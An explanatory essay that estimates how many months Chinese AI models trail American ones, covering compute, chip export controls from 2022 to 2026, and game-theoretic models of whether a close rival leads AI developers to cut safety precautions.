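At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. It scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between. But in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had ranked third on the index a day after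 its announcement, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). American companies released stronger models in the months between. Artificial Analysis also changed its tests, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones, which explains part of the fall in rank.

A difference of 18 points doesn't tell a reader how long China would need to catch up. Researchers therefore usually convert scores into time.

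### From test scores to months

Researchers measure the AI gap in months by testing the follower's best model, finding when the leader first released one as good, and counting the months between the two releases.

Z.ai, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tested it on programming, science, mathematics and cyber tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on 11 December 2025:

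11 December 2025 to 16 June 2026 = 6 months and 5 days

On cyber tasks alone, the closest match was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, so the gap was a little over four months. The gap for the same Chinese model can therefore vary by skill.

To say that two models are equally good overall, CAISI has to turn many test results into one number. It borrows a method from school examinations, where statisticians estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI (2026) gives the formula in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026:

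probability of success = σ(ability of the model − difficulty of the task)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point lead that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI found that the Chinese model performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025, so it estimated that the model was eight months behind.

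Often no earlier American model has exactly the same score, because companies improve their models in jumps. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. GPT-5 scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. American models passed Kimi's score between those two releases, so the gap is between five and eight and a half months. Kimi's score is also uncertain, with a range of 148 to 159.

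The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day the follower releases a model, then grows by a month every month until the next release if the leader improves steadily. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each one is four months behind at launch. Just before the next release, the old model is ten months behind, and the average over the period is seven. The national gap swings less because China has several strong developers with different release dates, but a test at launch still tends to give a lower figure than an average over a year.

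### Why the estimates differ

The lowest estimates come mainly from developers' own tests and from people who trust them. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both countries, puts the gap at two to three months. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro did as well as American models released that February and March, which implied a gap of about two months. CAISI estimated eight months, using tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some that are not public.

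CAISI's test results show how this can happen. On a university-run set of mathematics problems for schools, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer who mostly reports tests like the first will find hardly any gap. Developers can also tune a model to public tests, even without meaning to cheat, but they can't easily tune it to a test they have never seen.

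CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to stay ahead of China, and outsiders can't check its private tests. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and Epoch AI, which is not part of any government, reaches a similar figure. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that led its index in that period was American.

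Epoch AI also found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. This figure often appears in arguments about China, although it does not compare countries. American companies publish some open models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. Comparing open models with closed ones and comparing China with the United States still gave similar results in the spring of 2026, because Kimi K2.6 was open and scored slightly higher than Alibaba's best closed model.

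The four months are also partly a result of a generous rule. Epoch AI reran its index many times on random samples of the test scores, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the reruns. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the gap is six months. The average difference in points gives a similar answer. It was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024:

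8 ÷ 14 × 12 = about 7 months

Epoch AI expects even its own estimates of the gap to be low, because open models do worse on private tests and American companies don't always release their best models.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills. The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The institute tested only hacking skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

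Even within hacking, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in skill. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack, CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57 per cent and China's GLM-5.2 only 21. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported similar results for Moonshot's new model in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages.

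| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results, in CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 2 |
| Graylin | China and the United States | 2–3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models and the best closed ones, cyber only | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 |
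| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | China and the United States | 7 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 |

Reports from the autumn conflict on whether the gap is narrowing. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence wrote on 5 October that the top Chinese models were 3 per cent behind, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, he was comparing scores on a single public test, LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. These scores show that the Chinese model was competitive on that test, but a percentage difference in scores can't be converted into a lead in months. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six- to seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap has grown since Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

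### Compute, chips and other inputs

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2025 that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. His estimate is consistent with growth in the early 2020s, when the compute used to train the largest models increased roughly four to five times a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half.

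Ten times is a reasonable figure for the American lead in AI computing power, though estimates vary a lot. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues located about 75 per cent of the computing power in their data in the United States and 15 per cent in China, a fivefold American lead. But their data covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and they counted machines by location, so a cluster that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia does not count as Chinese.

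The ratios are larger for single models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train V4 Pro. Its estimates are about seven times as high for GPT-5 and about 50 times as high for xAI's Grok 4, though it labels both of these American figures speculative. None of these numbers is evidence that China leads or is near parity.

The difference between individual chips is also large. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT should perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the task. Huawei would need around 20 chips to match the rated speed of one Rubin. Rubin also has twice the memory and moves data about five times as fast. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, but SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, can't buy the best chipmaking machines and struggles to produce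 enough.

Cheap electricity makes it easier to run many inefficient chips, and China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this matters little for now, because industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and developers can't use power without chips. She also says that China has less electricity per person than the United States, but this is a weaker argument because a data centre needs spare power in one place. If Chinese companies ever make enough chips, electricity could become a real advantage.

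Private investment is even more unequal than compute. Stanford University's AI Index put it at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China in 2024, though these figures leave out state funding, which is important in China. Chinese developers can still raise money. Investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion by July 2026, although its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI. But Lea thinks the Chinese AI industry could lose money until 2030, because more than 1,100 language models compete for customers at very low prices.

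People of Chinese origin made up 36 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, according to figures cited by Qian. Of 100 such researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there six years later. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and they have less compute for trying out new ideas. But the 87 had already chosen to live in the United States, so their staying doesn't show what younger researchers in China will do. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, a sign both of scarcity and of how much a small group of Chinese researchers can achieve.

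### Why so much less compute has cost China only months

If Alexander's conversion were complete, Chinese models would be one to two years behind. The measured gap is about half that. Epoch AI's estimates for a few models show how loosely compute and ability go together:

| Model | Country | Release | Training operations (× 10²⁴) | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
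| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came out half a year after Grok 4 and scored about the same with roughly 1 per cent of the compute. Even if Epoch AI's guess for Grok 4's compute is several times too high, the difference is still very large. xAI also used far more compute than OpenAI and got a weaker model, so some of the difference reflects how well each company used its chips.

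Developers that are behind benefit from everyone's progress in training methods. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 about eight months later, so by that estimate it should have needed half as much compute as GPT-5, but it used about a seventh. Better methods can explain a factor of two, which leaves a factor of more than three unexplained.

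Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, may account for part of the rest. The developer gets some of the benefit of the other company's training without paying for it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its Claude models, and it blamed Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, among others. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design. Anthropic can't see how much its rivals gained from the exchanges, and it has a commercial reason to say that they copy.

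Chinese developers also have more compute than the chips in China provide, because they rent American chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German report, cites The Information's finding that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3.

Companies use compute to run experiments and answer customers' questions as well as to train their best models. A country with a tenth of the chips can gather enough to train one strong model, but it will run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. The American advantage may therefore show up less in test scores than in how many copies of a model each country can run. Compute could also become more important. Training by trial and error after the basic model is finished takes a rising share of American companies' compute, and Qian thinks Chinese companies are further behind in the specialised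 data this requires.

### Export controls, 2022 to 2026

The United States has tried to widen the compute gap since 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aims of the restrictions and also mentions limits on supplies for Chinese supercomputers.

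Nvidia soon designed a chip for China, the H800, that stayed within the limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek used it to train the models that made the company famous in early 2025. By then BIS had already extended the limits to cover the H800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) presents the new rules as a more effective way to meet the original aims, and The National Law Review (2023) explains that they kept the 2022 licence requirements for the whole of China. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 to comply with the new rules.

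The Biden administration added two more sets of rules before it left office. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* tightened the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which extended licensing to much of the world, with exceptions for countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

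President Trump then changed course on chips more than once. His administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to resume them. In December he said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the American government got a quarter of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. The rule also caps sales of each product to China at half of what the seller ships to American customers. Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers and was slow to let companies import the H200, so American permission alone did not close much of the gap.

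In November 2026, Washington turned to rented chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November and covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H100:

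1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Running at a typical 40 per cent of their rated speed, that many chips would need about six months to do the computation that went into DeepSeek V4 Pro, and many years for the largest American models. BIS counts the chips in linked data centres together, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a company can't get round the limit by spreading one training run over several connected sites.

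The strongest evidence that American chips matter comes from the Chinese companies that stand to lose them. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its compute abroad, because Chinese data centres can't make up the shortfall. Its Kimi K4 model might then be delayed until mid-2027 (Reuters, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date.

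These delays are weaker evidence about the new rule itself. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly have caused much of Z.ai's delay. One of Reuters' sources blamed part of that delay on better defences against distillation. A source at DeepSeek also worried about distillation, according to SBS's *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, a South Korean report, and passed on an internal estimate that the gap with the best American models would grow to nine months, from three to six, if American companies blocked distillation completely. The sources are anonymous and mostly describe what they expect to happen.

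Critics of the controls have a good argument from the record between 2022 and mid-2026. Chinese companies kept producing strong models, and the gap stayed at about seven months on average. Lea says that Chinese researchers have learned to get more out of domestic hardware, and he doubts that the restrictions are useful. Chips have also got through the controls. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that Nvidia's B300, a chip far more advanced than the H200, was found in a data centre that China Telecom uses. The controls may also strengthen Chinese chipmakers in the long run by guaranteeing them customers. Alibaba's chief executive said in November that domestic chips would support all of the company's training.

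The controls have probably slowed China, but the gap alone can't show by how much. Even a steady gap is consistent with the controls working, since China might have caught up completely without them. They had little chance to work fully while Moonshot could rent chips in Indonesia that it couldn't buy in Beijing. The November 2026 rule is a better test, and its effects should show in the models that Chinese companies release in 2027.

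### The AI gap and the gap in general power

China's best AI models are close to the American level in quality, but it has far fewer chips, with perhaps a fifth or a tenth as much total computing power. Its position in general power is almost the reverse, since its economy is larger than the American one at purchasing power parity but produces only about a third as much per person.

The AI gap can also change much faster. China's military spending has stayed at about a third of America's since 2015, and its composite ratio took 15 years to rise from 13 to 43 per cent. Within three years, the lag of Chinese models has ranged from four to 14 months. One strong release from Moonshot can shorten it by months, and a rule on renting chips might lengthen it by a similar amount.

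Lists of past great powers can't establish how small an AI gap must be for a country to count as a peer. China has not reached parity, as no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023. But it meets the more modest standard of being able to compete seriously, because its companies reproduce within a year most of what the best American models can do. Their speed in doing so is weak evidence of how widely Chinese businesses use the models. A seven-month lead could also matter far more if AI began to improve itself quickly.

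## Does a close rival lead AI developers to take more risk?

In most formal models of a technology race, developers take more risk when a rival is close behind, provided that being first is very valuable and precautions take time. There are exceptions. For example, a developer that has fallen behind may take more risk than one that is level with its rival, because gambling may be its only way to win. Researchers have hardly begun to test these predictions on real people.

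The models come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. A close rival here is one with a similar ability to build the technology, whatever the size of the two economies.

### A race without luck

Much of the later work builds on a short model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each team has four quantities to consider:

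- Capability (c) is how well the team would do in the race if it took no precautions. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Safety (s) is the team's choice of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the chance that the team's AI works without a disaster.
- The team's score is c − s, so precautions cost speed. The team with the highest score wins for certain.
- Enmity (e), from 0 to 1, is how much a team minds losing. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

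Only the winner's AI matters, so the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. The laggard therefore compares two payoffs:

let the leader win: (1 − e) × s

overtake: s − Δ

Overtaking pays more whenever s is greater than Δ ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it stops at that point:

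leader's safety = Δ ÷ e (or 1, if Δ is greater than e)

chance of disaster = 1 − Δ ÷ e

When enmity is 0.5 and the gap is a wide 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. With a narrow gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If the leader in the narrow race chose 0.5 instead, the laggard would get a payoff of 0.25 by losing but almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. The leader would then cut its own safety level, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader reached 0.2.

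Under the formula, two exactly equal teams would take no precautions and would be certain to cause a disaster. This result is too extreme to be a forecast, since it follows partly from defining zero safety as certain disaster. The formula is more useful for showing what raises or lowers the danger.

Hostility matters as much as the gap. When the gap is wide, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 60 per cent, although neither team has become better at building AI. China's rise in general power could therefore have made an AI race more dangerous by making Washington and Beijing more afraid of each other, even if the gap in AI stayed the same.

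In this model, a peer is a rival whose capability gap with the leader is small compared with both the leader's enmity and the speed lost to precautions. Precautions matter because the model puts capability and safety on the same scale, so a gap of 1 equals all the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains the maximum capability in a similar way, as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

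The American lead has averaged seven months so far. If complete precautions would delay the leader by 14 months, that lead is roughly a gap of 0.5, and at the highest enmity the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If they would delay it by only six months, the gap is more than 1, and the leader can take every precaution and still be ahead, however hostile its rival. Nobody knows how long complete precautions would take, so the lead in months alone can't show whether a rival is dangerously close.

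### More teams, and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity toward one another, so the leader has to worry only about the team in second place. This is a problem for the usual argument about China, because several American companies are closer to the front than any Chinese one. On this reasoning, the leading American company would cut corners on safety because of its rivals in California, and a Chinese company further back would make no difference.

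The argument about China is stronger if enmity varies between rivals. Suppose an American rival trails by 0.1 but would lose little if the leader won, so its enmity is 0.2. It overtakes only if the leader chooses a safety above 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. A Chinese rival trails by 0.4 but has an enmity of 1, so it overtakes at any safety above 0.4. The Chinese rival therefore sets the limit, although it is four times as far behind. Whether this example matches reality depends on how much worse each rival thinks losing would be.

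The most surprising result in the paper is that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. When teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own, each of two teams has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount raises that chance by the same amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at this level:

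s = μ ÷ (2e)

When each team knows only its own capability, its safety is c ÷ (1 + e). When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety is Δ ÷ e, as before. Safety can't go above 1 in any of these cases. Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing (%) | Teams know only their own capability (%) | Teams know both capabilities (%) |
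|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |

A team that knows neither its own capabilities nor its rivals' can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race, so it tends to be careful. When teams know only their own capabilities, only the weak ones cut corners. When they also know their rivals' capabilities, a strong leader will cut corners too if it sees another strong team just behind. This makes full knowledge the most dangerous situation in the second and third rows. In the last row, where enmity is lower, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge because a leader that can see a moderate gap has no reason to cut corners.

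Extra teams usually increase the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of a disaster from zero to 60 per cent if the teams know nothing, and from 42 to 67 per cent if they have full knowledge.

### When a laggard gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wide gap is always safer than a narrow one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a narrow gap can be safer. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology over many periods. In each period, a state can wait or deploy what it has. It can also deploy a weaker version than the best it knows how to build, which is safer because it understands that version better.

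A win has a payoff of 0, a loss has a payoff of −e (where e is again enmity, between 0 and 1), and a disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Deployment can lead to a win, a disaster or neither.

A simplified example shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The other 50 per cent of the time nothing happens, and it loses later:

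wait: −e

gamble: (0.3 × 0) − (0.2 × 1) − (0.5 × e) = −0.2 − 0.5e

Gambling is better when a state's enmity, e, is above 0.4. A state with an enmity of 0.3 waits, since waiting yields −0.30 and gambling yields −0.35. A state with an enmity of 0.6 gambles, since gambling yields −0.50 and waiting yields −0.60.

If the laggard catches up, the race becomes safer even though it is closer. The laggard now knows more, so it can deploy an equally effective system with a much lower risk of disaster, perhaps 5 per cent instead of 20. It also has a fair chance of winning if it waits.

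According to Stafford and colleagues, this happens when enmity is high and the laggard's existing technology is good enough to give it a real chance. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak, it waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. If both enmity and the value of deploying early are low enough, neither state takes any risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, credits the paper with showing the particular dangers of closely matched competitors, but that describes only the case in which the laggard waits.

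In this model, a peer is a state with the same level of technical knowledge. The most dangerous rival may be a near-peer, which is desperate because it is behind but still close enough to compete. Based on the evidence about AI so far, China looks more like a near-peer than an equal or a state too far behind to compete. Whether it would take more risk depends on how bad its leaders think losing would be.

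The paper's other main result concerns safer technology. A safer version of a dangerous technology may not make disaster less likely, because people often respond to a safer product by using it more recklessly, an effect economists call risk compensation.

The laggard with an enmity of 0.3 refused to gamble at a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If a researcher finds a way to halve that risk, deployment brings a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The gamble is then worth −0.1 − 0.15 = −0.25, which is better than −0.30 for waiting, so the laggard deploys, and the chance of disaster from its choice rises from zero to 10 per cent. The more hostile laggard, with an enmity of 0.6, was going to gamble anyway, so the same research halves the danger.

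In Stafford and colleagues' example with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back from using their most powerful versions of a technology when the risk of using them is above about 20 per cent, and always use them when it is below about 17 per cent. Safety research that moves the risk from just above this range to just below it makes a disaster more likely overall, though further improvements reduce the danger. Sharing safety research is therefore most likely to increase the danger between moderately hostile states, and when the improvement is small. This result concerns research on the most powerful version of a technology. Making a weaker version safer could persuade states to use that one instead.

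### Luck and secrecy

In real research, the better team does not always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model. They call the importance of a small lead "decisiveness", written m. If one state's score is ahead of the other's by some amount, its chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

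With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 52 per cent if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10 and over 99 per cent if m is 50. As m rises without limit, luck disappears and the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

For two equal states that know they are equal, the equations have a simple solution. Each chooses a safety of 2 ÷ (m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. Unequal states require a numerical solution. With an enmity of 0.9, the chances of disaster are:

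| Decisiveness (m) | Equal rivals (%) | One rival ahead by 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 56 | 41 |
| 10 | 78 | 53 |
| No luck | 100 | 44 |

In this model, a peer is a state with similar research capability, and it is more dangerous than a distant rival only if small leads matter a lot. When luck is very important (the first row), equal rivals take every precaution because cutting corners hardly improves their chances of winning. The unequal race carries a small danger, which comes from the state that is behind.

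Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much better idea of what a bomb required, and spending rose rapidly. An AI race could become more dangerous in the same way if the American and Chinese governments came to believe they knew the last steps, even if they were wrong.

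Their results on secrecy are also less pessimistic than those of Armstrong and colleagues. Making capabilities public increases the danger when decisiveness is high. But it reduces the danger when decisiveness is low, because a state that can see it is far behind may stop trying. In one of their examples, the effect reverses when m is about 6.

Their best supporting case is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A government can therefore race hard against a rival that is far behind.

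But bad information doesn't easily explain why the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Fear of a rival can start a programme that then continues for other reasons. The missile figures also show only how many weapons the United States built, not which precautions it skipped.

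Of the four groups, only Emery-Xu and colleagues connect research capability directly with general national power. They treat it as something a state already has when the race begins, "determined exogenously by existing attributes such as GDP and military expenditures". This is a poor approximation for AI, since no one would predict a seven-month lag from China's GDP or military budget. General power affects the race less directly, by providing money for chips and researchers and by making each side more worried about the other. None of the models includes the date when China became a peer competitor in general power.

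### The prisoner's dilemma

People often call an AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025), works out when an AI race fits this description. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that could replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance.

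Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI first. The payoffs depend on four numbers:

- A is the value of being first.
- B is the value of being second, which is positive because the second country can also use AGI.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first against one that accelerates. It is less than one half.

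If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, but both countries then bear the cost c. It gains from accelerating if:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If the other country is already accelerating, the cost c is unavoidable, so matching it always pays. The inequality therefore decides which game the countries are playing. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The left-hand side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. One country's expected payoffs, for a low and a high cost of acceleration, are:

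| Cost (c) | Neither accelerates | It accelerates alone | The other accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating gives a country 66 instead of 60 if the other holds back, and 50 instead of 34 if the other accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, though if both held back, each would get 60. When the cost is 30, a country does better to hold back if it expects the other to hold back (60 instead of 46), and to accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate (30 instead of 14). This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. The outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to hold back.

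With the same numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 53 per cent likely to do so (16 ÷ 30). If the loss from a disaster were 100 instead of 30, a 16 per cent chance would be enough. Countries that fear a disaster more can therefore cooperate with less trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, no amount of trust is enough.

The two countries in the RAND model are identical, so they are peers by assumption. Suppose instead that one country leads, with a 90 per cent chance of being first when both choose the same pace and an 85 per cent chance when only the laggard accelerates. The laggard then gains 0.05 × 80 = 4 by accelerating but loses 10, so it no longer has a reason to start a race. A peer in this sense is a country that can noticeably improve its chance of coming first by going faster.

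Abraham and colleagues also let the game last for many rounds, with AGI arriving at random. Countries then care about what they earn from ordinary AI in the meantime, and each can threaten to accelerate for good if the other does. This threat can keep both from accelerating, even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both earn more in the meantime when neither accelerates than when both do. Each must also be able to detect the other's acceleration. The threat stops deterring when AGI seems close, because a country that accelerates first may win before the other can respond.

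*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar result for two companies that can choose any speed from a complete pause to a flat-out race. They race if the danger is small and keep pace with safety research if it is great. In between, either outcome is possible. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but the companies may still race even if it moves almost as fast as development can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in its review of recent models, notes that this restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy, because the teams in their model choose only once and make no promises that would need checking.

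### How far the assumptions hold

The assumption of a single winner matters most. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the first team to finish determines the outcome, and in the RAND model the incentive to race depends on the difference between A and B. If the second country could soon do most of what the first could, that difference would be small, and even a modest risk of disaster would end the prisoner's dilemma. So far, AI has had no obvious finish line. Hatz finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses far beyond weapons. Assuming a single winner would be much more reasonable if an early lead in AI could quickly grow into a decisive strategic advantage.

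*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) keeps the race to the finish but adds a market, which teams share along the way in proportion to their speed. A team earns nothing from this market if customers find out that it has ignored safety. Suppose an unsafe team is twice as fast as a safe rival. It would take two-thirds of the market instead of half, but if the chance of being found out is more than 25 per cent, it would earn more there by being safe, ignoring the cost of precautions. The final prize still rewards speed, so the market restrains developers only if it is worth a lot compared with that prize. That is more likely for ordinary commercial products than for a military project, where the government that buys the system may also want to hide its faults.

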